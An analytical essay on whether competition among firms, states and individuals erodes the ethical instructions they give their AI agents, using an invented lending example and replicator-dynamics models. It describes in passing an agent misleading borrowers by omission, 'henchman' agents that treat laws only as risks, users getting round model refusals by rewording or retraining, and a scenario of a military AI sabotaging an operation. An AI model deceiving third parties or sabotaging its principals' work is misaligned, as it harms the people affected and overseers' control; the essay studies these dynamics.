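# Whether competition drives out those who tell their AI to act ethically

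## What the claim is and how competition could undo it

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for someone. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text for a person to act on, it can answer customers, place orders, or draft and send documents. Economists and lawyers call whoever delegates the work the principal, which may be a person, a firm or a state. Much AI safety research aims to build agents that reliably do what their principals want. The hope is that obedient agents will mostly behave decently, because most people would like their AI to.

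But principals compete with each other, firms for customers, states for power, and people for jobs and income. If ethical conduct by their AI puts principals at a disadvantage, those who ask for it may lose ground to those who don't. Over the years, fewer and fewer AI systems would then act ethically, even though all of them still obeyed.

Alder and Birch are imaginary lenders that use the same rented AI model to talk to applicants for personal loans. Only Alder has a standing instruction that its agent must never leave a borrower with a false idea of what the loan will cost. When an applicant asks about borrowing $5,000 over five years at 18%, Alder's agent tells her that she will pay back $7,868 in all, including a $250 fee. Birch's agent tells her that the payment is $127 a month, which is true, and moves on to the signature. Birch gets a larger share of its applicants to sign than Alder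 does.

### Two kinds of alignment

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that in American law, a human agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and owes the principal loyalty. Software doesn't consent to this arrangement and isn't deterred by lawsuits, but the same roles apply. When an applicant chats with Alder's agent, the lender is the principal and the applicant is a third party, so she depends on what the lender told the agent to do.

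Economists have long worried that agents will serve themselves, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that this closely resembles the worry that an AI system will pursue badly specified goals. The question about Alder and Birch assumes that this problem is solved, since both lenders have agents that serve them perfectly well.

The standard name for this kind of service is intent alignment. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motive, not ability, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if it was trying to please them. The definition also doesn't specify what is right, so an aligned AI can make moral mistakes or serve someone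 who has no interest in morality. *Truthful AI* (2021), a study of how to build and govern AI that does not lie, points out that an AI may be aligned with a principal who wants to deceive other people. Birch's agent roughly fits that description.

Value alignment asks for something else: an AI that acts on good values whatever its principal wants. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, puts it at the end of a list of six things an AI could align with, which runs from the principal's instructions through intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests to values. A value-aligned agent would have told Birch's applicant about the $7,868. (Usage is loose. Riedl and Desai also apply "value alignment" to AI that acts on its users' values, which is closer to Christiano's idea.)

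The options in the middle of Gabriel's list also cause problems for Alder. Suppose Alder's written rule forbids misleading borrowers, but its managers praise only signed loans. An agent that follows the rule stays candid, but one that infers Alder's real preferences from the managers' behaviour might not. Asking what the managers would want if they were rational and well informed wouldn't help either because, as Gabriel observes, alluding to Hume, such people can still want to harm others.

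### The convergence claim

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) connect the two kinds of alignment in *Law-Following AI*: if principals want their agents to behave ethically, intent alignment will produce ethical behaviour. We can call this the convergence claim. It is close to true by definition, provided the agent is competent enough to recognise, for example, when a true sentence will mislead. But they add that some principals have bad intentions, so intent alignment alone doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour.

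Competition can leave the convergence claim true while making its "if" condition less common. Suppose Alder makes 60 of every 100 loans today and 10 of every 100 in ten years. The claim holds at both times, because Alder's agent is candid, as Alder wants, and Birch's agent does what Birch wants. Both agents would also get a perfect score for following instructions in both years, even though the share of borrowers who hear the full price would have fallen from 60% to 10%.

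Obedient software also removes a safeguard that human staff provide. Some of Birch's human loan officers would have mentioned the total anyway, because they would have felt bad keeping quiet. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar point about law. People comply partly from fear of penalties and partly from respect for the law, so an agent without that respect may break the law more readily. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) cite the 1991 Soviet coup, which collapsed after special forces commanders refused the plotters' order to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. A workforce of intent-aligned agents does not refuse bad instructions in this way, so it matters much more who gives them.

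### Whose constraint it is, and where the law comes in

Alder's sentence is an ethical constraint because it forbids conduct that Alder could profit from and that enforcement of the law doesn't already prevent. If regulators reliably punish outright lies about interest rates, a rule against such lies puts Alder at no disadvantage to Birch, which has to avoid them as well. Letting an applicant focus on $127 a month may be lawful or unlawful, depending on the country and the small print. O'Keefe and colleagues remark that plenty of wrong conduct is lawful, often for good reason.

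The word "enforces" matters in that definition because an agent may ignore a law that is not enforced. O'Keefe and colleagues use the name "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that treats legal prohibitions only as risks to its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop. Suppose a statute requires lenders to state the total cost, but no regulator ever reads the chat logs. A henchman at Birch would skip the disclosure, and Alder would be at the same disadvantage for merely obeying the law as for being ethical. From the principal's side, they write, every built-in duty to follow the law "is a tax on the principal's goals". They expect healthy demand for henchmen if developers sell them and the law doesn't get in the way, even though most people would be horrified to learn what their agent had done for them. They offer this forecast without survey evidence,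 but the mechanism is easy to believe. A lender that wants restraint has to ask for it in the instructions, but Birch need never order its agent to mislead anybody. It can ask for signatures and not check how the agent gets them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a passage by the researchers Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan on how people hand unethical work to others in this way.

Developers can also impose constraints. Riedl and Desai describe how developers train a model on examples of preferred answers, then score its outputs and adjust it. The model then resists requests that break the developer's standards of honesty and harmlessness. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, ethical constraints in the alignment literature usually come from the developer.

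If the model that the two lenders share refuses to mislead anyone, Alder and Birch lose the same sales and neither gains on the other. Competition then shifts to the developers. Birch may look for a model that refuses less or, if it has the hardware and skill, run one that never had the training, like the malicious users whom Riedl and Desai consider. MacAskill and Davidson set out the general argument that profit, user satisfaction and military demand push developers towards AI that helps with everything or that each customer can adjust. On this argument, determined users also get round the remaining restrictions by rewording requests, splitting up tasks or retraining the model. In one of their scenarios, an army's AI judges an operation unjust and sabotages it, and the government then brings in a rival company's model that just follows instructions.

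Developers have another reason to leave ethical choices to their customers. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and O'Keefe and colleagues recount that critics took this as proof that AI companies were imposing their politics on users. If developers respond to such criticism by leaving more ethical choices to customers, the sentence in Alder's instructions matters more.

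### Five routes by which restraint can decline

If Alder loses so many loans through candour that it can't pay its funders, it closes, its applicants go to Birch, and its instruction disappears. This is the most visible way competition could remove the instruction, and it requires the largest financial loss.

If the cost is smaller, Alder survives, but Birch's higher profits let it grow faster, and even a slight yearly gap in growth compounds. Alder's agent stays just as candid but serves a shrinking share of borrowers.

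Alder's managers might instead study Birch's results and delete the sentence. In this case, no firm has failed or shrunk. AI makes such imitation unusually easy. A lender that wanted its human sales staff to be less candid would have to retrain hundreds of people and deal with those who resisted, whereas Alder can edit a line of text in an afternoon and could restore it just as fast.

Alternatively, the managers keep the rule and the owners replace them. The new manager, hired to close the gap with Birch, has no attachment to a rule someone else wrote. This differs from imitation because a different person now decides, and nobody has changed their mind. A takeover of Alder by Birch would have the same effect.

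Finally, someone who hopes to found a third lender on Alder's principles may never open it, because investors compare her projected returns with Birch's and put their money elsewhere. Her firm would then not appear in bankruptcy records or market-share tables, which makes the process harder to measure. A study that finds few scrupulous firms going bankrupt has tested only the first of these five routes.

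States and individuals can lose ground in the same five ways, though the weights differ.

| Route | For a state | For an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Conquest or collapse, both rare | Bankruptcy, also rare; quitting a trade is likelier |
| Loss of share | Less military and economic weight, fewer allies | Less wealth, fewer clients or followers |
| Imitation | Adopting a rival's looser rules for its AI | Copying the instructions of a better-paid colleague |
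| Replacement | An election, a coup or a reshuffle | Applies only to someone who holds a post |
| Never founded | A restrained programme that gets no budget | A scrupulous newcomer who never enters the trade |

A government will almost never cease to exist because it forbids its AI agents some profitable or militarily useful conduct. But it may lose influence, and long before it does, its ministers may abandon the rule because a rival ignores it. Fear of falling behind is enough to prompt this, so it can happen before the rule has done any visible harm. The law is also a weaker check on states, since immunity doctrines often shield officials from the consequences of unlawful acts. A Lawfare article making the case for law-following agents in government therefore calls for agents that refuse to break core constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. Unlike a minister's instruction,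 such a constraint would outlast a change of minister.

Competition is most likely to put pressure on individuals through their income and standing. A freelancer whose agent won't exaggerate her experience may get less work than one whose agent will. She can keep refusing to exaggerate for decades if she accepts a somewhat lower income, but her agent will handle less business. Individuals also often rent their agent from a company with interests of its own. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds the same item at $450 and $425 and picks the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. An agent like this may put the company's interests first even if the shopper has asked it to act ethically.

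### What the erosion argument needs

Competition can wear restraint away only if restraint has a net cost. The gain that Alder forgoes has to exceed the penalties it avoids plus the extra business its candour brings in. Suppose, with invented figures, that Birch earns $40 more per applicant by keeping quiet about totals, and that refunds and fines take back $10 of it on average. If Alder's reputation brings repeat customers worth $35 per applicant, Alder is $5 ahead and competition gives it no reason to change. If the reputation is worth only $15, Alder is $15 behind. The logic of the argument doesn't determine which case is usual. MacAskill and Davidson point to constraints that should cost almost nothing because they matter only in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, that hardly any customer considers when choosing an AI.

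The cost must also last, and it may not, because Birch's advantage depends on applicants who don't ask for the total, and they may learn to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examined twelve language models whose recommendations favoured sponsored products, and found that a thirty-token user prompt (about twenty words) removed the effect in all twelve. If lending agents behave likewise, one informed question from an applicant would remove Birch's gain on her loan. The exception in the study is harmful sponsored products, where neither better-informed users nor comparison sites help. Public habits can also change the cost. MacAskill and Davidson think that people could come to expect ethical commitments from AI and be put off by systems without them, or could settle into treating AI as a pure instrument, and that early experience may decide which. Birch's advantage would fade in the first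 case and become permanent in the second.

Even a lasting cost makes no difference to how the AI is told to act unless it changes who gives the instructions or what they instruct. Alder may earn a rent, which is profit above what it needs to stay in business, and its owners may be content to spend part of it on candour. MacAskill and Davidson argue similarly that a handful of leading AI developers with very different cultures can all prosper, and that AI may advance too fast for markets to weed out choices with a small effect on profit. Their argument is more convincing for developers than for lenders, who are numerous and have had a long time to copy one another. Contented owners also protect only Alder's own instructions. Even if they refuse to sell, keep their manager and never change the instruction, Birch can still outgrow Alder, unless Alder has customers Birch can't reach or the whole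 market stops growing and each lender's share stays the same.

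## How a small cost of restraint becomes a loss of market share

How quickly Birch outgrows Alder depends mostly on the gap between their growth rates. Suppose the lenders that give their agents an ethical constraint start with $90 of every $100 of capital and grow by 3% a year, while all other lenders start with the remaining $10 and grow by 5%. After a year the two groups hold $92.70 and $10.50, so the restrained group's share has fallen from 90% to 89.8%. Hardly anyone would notice a drop that small, but the share keeps falling every year.

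Let x be the restrained share of capital and c the net cost of restraint, measured as the difference between the two yearly growth rates (here 2 points, or 0.02). If the unrestrained group grows at rate g, the restrained group grows at g − c, and the whole market grows at the weighted average of the two, g − cx. A group loses share at the rate by which its growth falls short of the market's. For the restrained group the shortfall is c(1 − x), and multiplying by its share gives

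dx/dt = −c · x(1 − x)

This is a simple case of the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives the general form, in which each type's share of a population grows or shrinks according to how far its payoff is above or below the average. The common growth rate g has dropped out, so a boom that lifts both groups equally does not change Alder's market share.

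The equation is easiest to use with the odds, x/(1 − x), because their natural logarithm falls by exactly c each year. The logarithm is about 2.2 at a 90% share, where the odds are 9 to 1, and zero at 50%, where the odds are even. The fall from 90% to 50% therefore takes about 2.2/c years, which is about 110 years if c is 0.02 and about 11 if c is 0.20. The fall from 50% to 10% takes just as long. The decline starts slowly, and with c at 0.02 the restrained group still has 88% of the market after ten years and 77% after fifty, so the decline might be almost invisible in a decade of market data.

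*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models a similar competition between investors with correct beliefs about economic growth and investors with mistaken ones. If the investors are otherwise identical, the mistaken ones eventually lose out, but in the calibrated model this process is "excessively slow". If their preferences differ even slightly, a mistaken investor can come to dominate the market. Similarly, if Alder's owners are more patient than Birch's and reinvest more of what they earn, Alder may grow faster despite lower profits.

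### What the cost consists of

The net cost has several parts:

c = B − pF − R

B is the gain from the forbidden conduct, p is the yearly chance of a sanction, F is the size of the sanction, and R is the extra income from restraint. All but p are in points of yearly growth. Suppose that hiding the total cost of loans adds 5 points to Birch's growth, that a regulator catches Birch one year in ten and sets it back by 30 points, and that Alder's reputation adds 1 point to Alder's growth. Then c is 5 − (30 × 1/10) − 1, or 1 point, and the restrained share takes about 220 years to fall from 90% to 50%. If nobody enforces the rules, c is 4 points and the fall takes about 55 years.

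These figures are invented, but they show how hard c would be to estimate. It is a small difference between larger numbers, so a modest error in any of them changes the forecast greatly. If the chance of a sanction is 8% instead of 10%, the fall takes about 140 years. At 12% it takes about 550. At 14% the net cost is negative, and Alder's group gains market share. An estimate of how often cheats get caught would rarely be precise enough to distinguish these cases.

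Because p and F are multiplied together, a huge fine that nobody ever pays adds nothing. *Trust or Check?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with an evolutionary model of users and the companies that create AI systems. In the model, the companies have robust incentives to build safe systems only when monitoring is affordable and the penalties for unsafe behaviour are meaningful.

### Copying can be much faster than growth

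So far no lender has changed its conduct. Now let each lender compare itself with one randomly chosen rival from time to time, and copy the rival's instructions if the rival earned more. One plausible rule makes the chance of copying proportional to the gap in earnings. With s comparisons a year, and Δ as the largest gap that could ever occur, this adds a second term to the equation:

dx/dt = −c · x(1 − x) − (s/Δ) · c · x(1 − x)

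The two terms have the same mathematical form. Fontanari (2024) proves in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* that this kind of copying produces the replicator equation in a very large population, even if players see only one another's latest results and copy only those who did better. Copying of this kind changes only how fast restraint declines. If lenders compare themselves once a year and the largest possible gap is 20 points, s/Δ is 5, and restraint declines six times as fast as through growth alone.

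Managers may instead follow the rule that Hofbauer and Sigmund call "imitate the better", under which a lender copies any rival that did better, however small the difference. The second term is then −s · x(1 − x), which does not depend on c. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes the same limit, in which selection is strong enough that only the order of the payoffs matters, so an arbitrarily small difference leads to the same outcome as a large one.

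| Years for restraint to fall from 90% to 50% | c = 0.2 points | c = 2 points | c = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | 1,100 | 110 | 11 |
| Growth, plus yearly copying in proportion to the gap | 180 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Growth, plus yearly copying of anyone who did better | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The bottom row is the worrying one because it shows that a cost too small to bankrupt any lender, or even to move market shares within a lifetime, could still remove most ethical constraints in a few years if managers copy quickly. This assumes that managers can see the gap in profits. Lenders' profits also vary with luck, which would usually hide a difference of 0.2 points. Under the proportional rule, luck slows copying because it increases the largest possible gap (Δ).

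Under the cruder rule, where managers copy whoever did better last year, cheating can spread even when it loses money on average. If the sanction rises from 30 points to 50 and the other figures stay the same, c becomes −1 point, an average loss. But in any given year nine out of ten cheating lenders escape the sanction and finish 4 points ahead of Alder, so cheating spreads from 10% of the market to half of it in under three years. Fontanari's proof fails for rules like this one, which ignore the size of the gap in results. Rare, heavy penalties may therefore protect restraint less than frequent, light ones with the same average cost.

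Copying can also spread restraint again once it becomes an advantage, but only if others still practice it. If no one does, someone would have to work out the advantage without an example to copy.

An experiment with AI agents combined failure and copying. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents answer hard multiplication problems. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. In one market, every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and every token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote cost 1 unit. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were reworded copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. Over 25 rounds, with about two agents replaced each round, accuracy fell from 37%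 to 10%. The surviving prompts told agents to answer without showing any reasoning. In eight of ten runs, the entire final population descended from one of the original agents.

The agents weren't told how the market paid, so they couldn't have planned this. Accuracy didn't fall in a control where the experimenters removed and copied agents at random. The market charged for tokens rather than rewarding wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong. An ethical constraint could disappear in the same way if the prompts that happen to contain it are also longer or slower. But accuracy at arithmetic isn't an ethical constraint, and the cost in the experiment was large. At first, an average agent earned 100 units a round and paid about 310, losing a fifth of its starting balance each round. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what a gap of 1 or 2 points would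 do.

### When the cost depends on how many rivals cheat

The gain from cheating probably depends on how many lenders cheat. As more lenders hide the total, more applicants learn to ask for it, so B shrinks. Borrowers who care about candour also have fewer candid lenders to choose from, so R grows.

Both effects can be added to the example, where B is 5 points and R is 1 at a 90% restrained share. If B falls by 0.15 points and R rises by 0.10 for every ten points of market share that restraint loses, then at a 50% share B is 4.4 and R is 1.4. Expected sanctions are still 3, so c is zero and the decline stops. If the share slips to 40%, c becomes negative and restrained lenders grow back. The market therefore settles into a stable mixture, half candid and half not, after fairly small changes in B and R. Without sanctions, the same changes leave c above zero at every share, and restraint disappears.

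*MemeEconomy* (2026) built one such effect into a tournament in which ten AI agents competed for approval points on Reddit forums. The tournament penalized agents that crowded into the same forum in the same round. The agents that made the fewest harmful choices finished at the top. Nine of the ten would have scored higher if they had refrained from their harmful choices.

Feedback can also run the other way. Suppose the regulator has the staff for a fixed number of cases a year. It catches each cheat one year in ten when a tenth of the market cheats, but only one year in fifty when half the market does. Expected sanctions drop from 3 points to 0.6, and c at the halfway mark is 2.4 points instead of zero. The stable mixture disappears, and with these figures there is a tipping point at a restrained share of about 93%. Restraint recovers if the share is above that point, because the regulator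 can keep up, and collapses if it is below. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, apart from ties, competition between two types can end in only three ways: one displaces the other, they coexist, or the starting point decides which wins.

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, find two of these patterns in a model of AI researchers who can follow ethics guidelines at a cost or ignore them. The researchers belong to groups, and if too few members of a group comply, everyone in it risks a loss. Depending on the model's parameters, either the whole population drifts towards ignoring the guidelines, or it can settle in one of two states, with either nobody or some researchers complying. Within a group, those who ignore the guidelines are always better off than those who comply. A researcher gains by complying only if that takes the group over the threshold, which is more likely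 in a small group. If half of all researchers comply and a group needs 60%, a member of a group of five has a 37.5% chance of being decisive, compared with 14% in a group of twenty. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend seeking agreement in small groups, where the cost of compliance is low and the perceived risk of failure is high.

A stable mixture of people doesn't guarantee a stable mixture of AI systems. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, imagine people who meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 3 each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return. They can't tell which type they have met, so when they are a minority they all cheat to protect themselves.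 A "moral AI" that can't cheat solves this problem because the other side can see it, and conditional cooperators respond to it by cooperating.

Selfish people can see it too, and they take the 5. They earn more, so selfishness spreads and demand for the moral AI falls. By Ao and Wu's formula, 28% of people use the moral AI when 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, but only 4% use it when 20% are. When conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, nobody uses it. Selection against them then stops because no one is left to exploit, so they would still like to cooperate, but no AI is under any constraint. Letting people refuse a partner can change this. In one possible outcome, everyone adopts the moral AI, even the selfish, because its users turn everyone else away. In others, selfish people still do better. These results are theoretical and assume that people can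 see the constraint, whereas Alder's applicants can't read its agent's instructions.

### What the model leaves out and what it would need

In the equation, a gap in earnings translates directly into a gap in growth. But if Birch pays out half of its extra profit as dividends, the gap in growth halves and the decline takes twice as long. Rents also matter, because an owner content with them may not bother to compare results with Birch's. Economists have proved theorems on the separate question of whether a shrinking lender eventually disappears, but those theorems rest on their own assumptions.

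The entry of new firms can keep a small cost from driving out restrained ones. If newcomers replace 5% of the market's capital each year and nine in ten of them are restrained, a net cost of 2 points lowers the restrained share only from 90% to about 85%, where it stays. This holds only if founders don't look at Birch's returns before deciding whether to be restrained. The model also leaves out deliberate policy by treating p and F as fixed, though a legislature might raise them once enough borrowers complain.

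Technology may change the cost of restraint before that cost has much effect on market share. Since the logarithm of the odds falls by the sum of c over the years, a gap of 10 points that lasts five years and then vanishes lowers the share only from 90% to about 85%. This supports MacAskill and Davidson's point that AI may change too fast for markets to weed out costly choices, as long as differences in growth are all that changes market share. But if managers copy anyone who did better, once a year, restraint has less than 4% of the market after the same five years.

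Applying the model to real lenders would require comparing the growth of restrained and unrestrained firms that are otherwise alike. The comparison would have to be made at several different restrained shares, because a single measurement of c can't distinguish a steady decline from a stable mixture. This is easier in simulations. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) sorted agents built on the model Kimi-K2 into three types, recorded what each type earned on average against every other, and put the results into the replicator equation. In one of the games, a single type took over from most starting mixtures. Real markets have no such table of payoffs. There is also rarely a record of how often managers look at a rival's results before they rewrite their own agent's instructions, and when c is small, that frequency affects the speed of decline more than c does.

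## When markets eliminate firms that do not maximize profit

A lender can lose market share without going out of business. If its share halves while the market triples, it is larger than before, even though it has kept its ethical constraint. Since the 1950s, economists have argued about whether competition also closes firms that spend money on goals other than profit. Their answers depend on who can enter the market, who supplies the capital and what owners do with their earnings.

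### The argument from natural selection

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists could predict how firms behave without assuming that managers know how to make money. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, although none of the drivers chose it for the petrol. In the same way, firms may stumble on profitable conduct, and those that do survive. Competition can therefore favour lenders that hide the total cost of a loan even if nobody at Birch has worked out that doing so is profitable, as long as lenders give their agents different instructions and those with candid agents run out of money sooner.

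According to Alchian, a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the largest possible ones, and it earns them by doing better than its actual rivals. He notes that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Alder could therefore stay candid and still survive for a long time if its competitors were badly run.

He also gave luck a large role, borrowing an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So we can learn little about whether strictness is profitable from a strict lender that has lasted a century, unless we know how many strict lenders there were to begin with.

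Friedman (1953) used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize their returns. Critics objected that businessmen, when asked, described their decisions quite differently. He thought asking them was about as useful as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives. In his view, a firm whose conduct happens to maximize returns will prosper and expand, and any other firm will lose resources unless outsiders keep adding to them. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary ideas in business strategy notes that Alchian made a much milder claim, that survivors would only be relatively good. Alder is safe as long as it covers its costs if Alchian is right, but eventually needs a subsidy if Friedman is.

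Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination* analysed employers who pay for a prejudice. In an invented example, an employer hires a man at $22 an hour because he dislikes the equally productive woman who would work for $20. Customers won't pay higher prices to cover the extra $2. A rival without the prejudice has lower costs, so it can cut prices and expand. In a competitive enough market, the prejudiced employer must either accept a lower income or leave.

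Alder's ethical constraint resembles discrimination in that the owners give up money for something they care about. That expense puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage whatever the motive, so anyone who expects markets to reduce discrimination has some reason to expect them to reduce ethical restraint too.

### Rents pay for restraint, and entry removes them

Suppose Alder and Birch each earn a gross return of 12% on capital that costs 8%. The 4-point difference is rent. Alder's owners spend 3 points of it on restraint, in this case candour. That leaves a return of 9%, which still covers the cost of capital, so Alder survives. Birch's owners keep all 4 points.

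This rent attracts new lenders, who compete for borrowers and push the gross return down. Those with Alder's constraint stop entering when the gross return reaches 11%, because they would then earn only the 8% that their capital costs, but those without it keep entering until the gross return reaches 8%. Birch then breaks even, while Alder earns 5% on capital that costs 8%.

How long Alder can survive this depends on how much of its capital is borrowed. If the owners put in all $100 million, they receive $5 million a year and can carry on for as long as they accept earning less than they could elsewhere. If they put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million at 8%, Alder earns $5 million a year but owes $6.4 million in interest. It has to borrow more each year to cover the difference, and after ten years the owners' $20 million is gone. Lenders typically get most of their funding from borrowing,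 so they are more exposed than a family firm without debts.

Spending the 3 points would not hurt Alder in this way if every newcomer had to spend them too. Newcomers would stop entering once the gross return fell to 11%, which would leave Alder with exactly 8%, and borrowers would pay for candour through slightly higher interest rates.

William Baumol concluded in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (1991) that competition in a perfect market leaves firms no money for voluntary virtue. The pressure that stops a lender from overcharging or wasting money also stops it from paying for candour, because a newcomer can copy everything about the lender except that expense. Baumol had argued earlier, in his work on contestable markets, that this pressure doesn't require many competitors. Even a town's only lender would face it if a rival could open and close again without losing any money. Real lenders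 have some protection, such as licences, records of who repays and customers who don't shop around. AI agents may weaken that protection, since a newcomer that rents its agent needs fewer branches and loan officers.

Some firms may be able to act ethically even in a crowded market. Thanassoulis (2023) models which kinds of misconduct can last in markets with few firms and in markets with many. In a working-paper version, Thanassoulis concludes that a market of many small firms can resist misconduct if existing firms react to newcomers by specializing in niches, or if the unethical choice stirs people's emotions. Alder might specialize in borrowers whom other lenders don't understand, which would preserve some of its rent. Emotion seems a weaker safeguard with AI agents, because the manager who edits Birch's instructions never meets the applicants.

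### Whether profitable conduct is inherited

Natural selection requires that offspring resemble their parents and that successful parents have more offspring. The economist Sidney Winter asked whether anything comparable holds for firms. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour firms that maximize profit. For that to happen, profitable conduct has to persist in the firm, and the firm has to use its profits to do more of the same. If Birch did well this year because of one persuasive salesman who then retired, its profits don't spread his methods. Profits also don't spread the methods that earned them if Birch's owner takes the money out for personal spending.

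Instructions to AI agents persist unusually well because they don't depend on particular employees staying, and a lender that doubles its business can use the same text in twice as many conversations. Selection should therefore work more reliably on them than on the habits of a sales team, as it did on the prompts in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues. But the text only partly determines an agent's conduct. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the same instructions may make Birch's agent more candid or Alder's less candid.

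Expansion is less certain. A lender that already serves every borrower it can reach cannot grow by reinvesting its extra profit, so giving its AI a more profitable instruction makes the owner richer but does not apply that instruction to any more applicants.

### Spite in markets with few firms

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that profit maximizers may not be the best survivors if firms have market power, meaning that one firm's actions affect the prices others can charge. Where a few lenders dominate, a lender can outlast its profit-maximizing rivals by giving up some profit, and some of its own chance of survival, in a way that hurts them more.

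Suppose two lenders in a town each lend $40 million at a margin of 4%, and so earn $1.6 million each. Every extra $10 million lent in the town lowers the margin by one point. If one of them lends $50 million, the margin falls to 3%. The expanding lender now earns $1.5 million, $100,000 less than before, but its rival earns only $1.2 million and is more likely to fail in a bad year. The tactic works because survival depends on how a firm does relative to its rivals, which was Alchian's point too. It stops working when there are hundreds of lenders, because one firm's expansion barely changes the margin and does little harm to any particular rival.

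Restraint usually helps a firm's rivals. When Alder's agent states the total and the applicant goes to Birch instead, Alder loses and Birch gains, so market power alone doesn't make candour a good tactic. But if Alder also pays for advertisements that teach people to ask every lender for the total, the campaign could cost Birch several times what it costs Alder. By Schaffer's mechanism, this form of restraint could survive in a small market even if it lowers Alder's profits.

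### Why firms that pay out their profits eventually fail

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) reaches almost the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In its model, a firm's earnings fluctuate randomly around an average. The manager decides how much risk to take and how much to pay investors, and the firm fails when its capital runs out. A profit-maximizing manager maximizes the expected value of these payouts, giving less weight to later ones.

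Such a manager pays out everything above a certain ceiling. Dutta and Radner assume that extra capital brings smaller and smaller returns, so beyond some point investors gain more from a dollar paid out than from a dollar kept in the firm. Because the firm's capital never exceeds the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will wipe it out, and over unlimited time such a run is practically certain. A manager who always pays out less than the firm earns on average lets its capital grow without limit, and this firm has some chance of surviving forever.

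Suppose a lender has $10 million of capital and earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $3 million. If it pays out everything above $10 million, it will eventually fail, after about 27 years on average. If it pays out only what exceeds $20 million, it will still eventually fail, but on average nearly 360 years after its capital reaches that level. If it instead pays out a steady $600,000 a year, it has a 59% chance of never failing, according to the standard formula for this kind of random process.

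This lender's owners can also pay for candour out of their dividends. If they take $300,000 instead of their full $600,000 and spend the other $300,000 on candour, the reserve grows just as fast, so the chance of survival is still 59%. If they take the full $600,000 and spend the $300,000 as well, the chance drops to 20%.

A manager who holds back money still has to attract investors. Dutta and Radner show that if investors can get the highest possible return elsewhere, only firms that maximize profit get funding. If the market return is below what the best firms could pay, a manager can match it and still keep something back. With enough variety among new firms, practically all the firms that survive after a long time will be ones that didn't maximize profit, even if new firms keep arriving.

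Under the theorem, building up reserves improves a firm's odds of survival, whether or not it behaves well. A lender that misleads borrowers and saves the proceeds has better odds than an equally thrifty lender that tells the truth. The result also requires that a firm that runs out of money can't raise more. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of the model and acknowledge that including them might change the results. This is a serious gap for Alder because a large reserve gives someone a good reason to buy the company, pay out the money and rewrite its AI's instructions.

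### Frugal owners and accurate investors

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, begin with an economy without a capital market. Owners foresee prices correctly, returns don't diminish as a firm grows, and each firm expands only out of its own earnings. The owners who survive are those with the highest marginal return on investment multiplied by their discount factor, a number below one that is higher for owners who care more about the future. If this figure stays clearly higher for one owner than for another, the second owner's share of capital shrinks towards zero, however much either of them enjoys spending money.

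A patient owner spends less of her wealth, so she can give up some profit to act ethically and still grow. If owners have logarithmic utility, a common assumption about preferences, one with a discount factor of 0.98 spends 2% of her wealth each year, and one with 0.95 spends 5%. The table adds a third lender, Cedar, which has a frugal owner and no ethical constraint.

| Lender | Return after paying for restraint | Share of wealth the owner spends | Yearly growth of capital |
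|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Birch | 12% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Cedar | 12% | 2% | 9.8% |

Alder outgrows Birch even though candour costs it 3 points a year, but Cedar outgrows both. Blume and Easley prove that if two owners are equally patient, the one who maximizes profit drives out the other, provided the maximizer's return is consistently higher. Frugality therefore protects Alder only until it has to compete with an equally frugal owner without scruples. Scrupulous owners might be more patient on average, perhaps because some run their firms with their grandchildren in mind, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are.

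Blume and Easley also give examples in which the market never settles down, because growing firms change prices and the new prices change which firms are most profitable. This cycle doesn't help Alder, because only profit maximizers take part in it in the long run.

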